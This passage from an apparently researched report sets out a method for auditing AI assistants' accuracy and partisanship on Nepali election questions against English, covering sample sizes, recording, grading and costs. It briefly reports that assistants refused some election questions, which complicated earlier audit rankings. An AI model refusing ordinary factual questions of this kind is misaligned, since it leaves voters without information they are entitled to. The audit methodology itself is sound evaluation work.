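Asking the same questions in both languages can reduce the number. Some questions are easy in any language and others are hard, and a paired comparison removes that variation. Only questions that the assistant gets right in one language and wrong in the other contribute to the measured difference. If D is the share of such questions, the number needed to detect a 10-point difference is

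n = 7.84 × (D − 0.1²) / 0.1²

| Right only in English | Right only in Nepali | D | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 14% | 38% | 290 |
| 17.5% | 7.5% | 25% | 190 |
| 15% | 5% | 20% | 150 |
| 12% | 2% | 14% | 100 |

In the top row, success in one language is unrelated to success in the other, so pairing gives no advantage. The exam results for Gemini 3.5 Flash in *INCLUDE-2.0* imply a D of just under 25 per cent for questions about particular places. If that holds for election questions in Nepali, the 200 factual questions are enough for the main comparison between Nepali and English, but not for fine distinctions within it. The 100 questions on voting procedure, taken alone, would reliably reveal only a gap of about 13 points or more.

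The questions must also be independent. Ten questions about the same registration deadline mostly test one fact, and so do repeated replies to one question. If each question gets m replies with a correlation of r between them, those replies count as m / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent replies. For example, six replies with a correlation of 0.6 count as 1.5 independent replies.

Each question still needs to be asked more than once. Wording had a large effect in the slant experiments, so with only one version of a question, a clumsy Nepali sentence could make the assistant look weak in Nepali. Replies to an identical question also vary. Three wordings, each asked twice, produce six replies per question in each language, which researchers should average into a single score before comparing the languages.

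### Recording and reporting the results

The National Democratic Institute recommends testing all the assistants at nearly the same time, because companies update them often. For every reply, researchers should record the full text, links, date and time, model version, and whether search was on. They should also save the cited pages, which may change. They should run the searches from Nepal, since location can affect the results, and ask each question in a new conversation with the memory feature off, so that earlier questions don't influence the reply.

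Each reply gets one of four grades: correct, incomplete, wrong or refused. Graders mark partisanship separately. For refusals, they note whether the assistant pointed the user to the Election Commission. The results should give the share of correct replies both for all questions and for only those the assistant tried to answer, because refusals made rankings in earlier audits hard to interpret. The institute also suggests checking whether an assistant follows its company's election policy in one language but not in another.

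The institute suggests that observers repeat the test every three months in the nine months before an election, and again afterwards if the result is disputed. Nepal elected its local governments to five-year terms in May 2022, so the next local elections are due in 2027.

Goldfarb and colleagues aim to keep 65 per cent of their questions the same from round to round and replace the others as events change. With 130 of the 200 factual questions unchanged, researchers could reliably detect a change of about 11 or 12 points between rounds.

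Forum AI keeps its questions secret so that companies can't train their models to pass the test. Election observers have a reason to publish their questions and the replies, because they want companies to correct mistakes before people vote. They could publish the assistants' incorrect replies to questions they are about to replace, and keep the rest private until after the election.

### What it would cost

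The institute's guide lists what observers need to budget for, including language skills, laptops and chatbot subscriptions, but gives no amounts. The estimates below are for two assistants. The factual questions produce 4,800 replies in Nepali and English and another 1,200 in the other three forms, each asked once. The questions on party positions and disputed claims produce 720 replies, with three wordings asked once each in Nepali and English.

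| Task | First round (hours) | Each later round (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing questions, variants and reference answers | 330 | 115 |
| Agreeing the record of disputed claims | 90 | 30 |
| Collecting replies | 60 | 40 |
| Grading 6,000 factual replies with an AI grader's help | 130 | 100 |
| Grading 720 political replies, three people each | 130 | 110 |
| Analysis and report | 120 | 60 |
| Total | 860 | 455 |

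If staff cost $8 an hour and access to the assistants costs $600 a round, the first round would cost about $7,500, each later one about $4,200, and four rounds roughly $20,000. The wage, fees and hours are assumptions, and grading time is especially uncertain. Stanley and colleagues' annotators took a median of 19 minutes for 30 comments, but an assistant's reply is usually longer, and graders may need to check it against a document.

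An organisation with less money should drop an assistant or a later round before it cuts questions. Putting the 200 factual questions to one assistant in a single round, in Nepali and English only, would take about 350 hours and cost around $3,000. This would measure accuracy but not partisanship.
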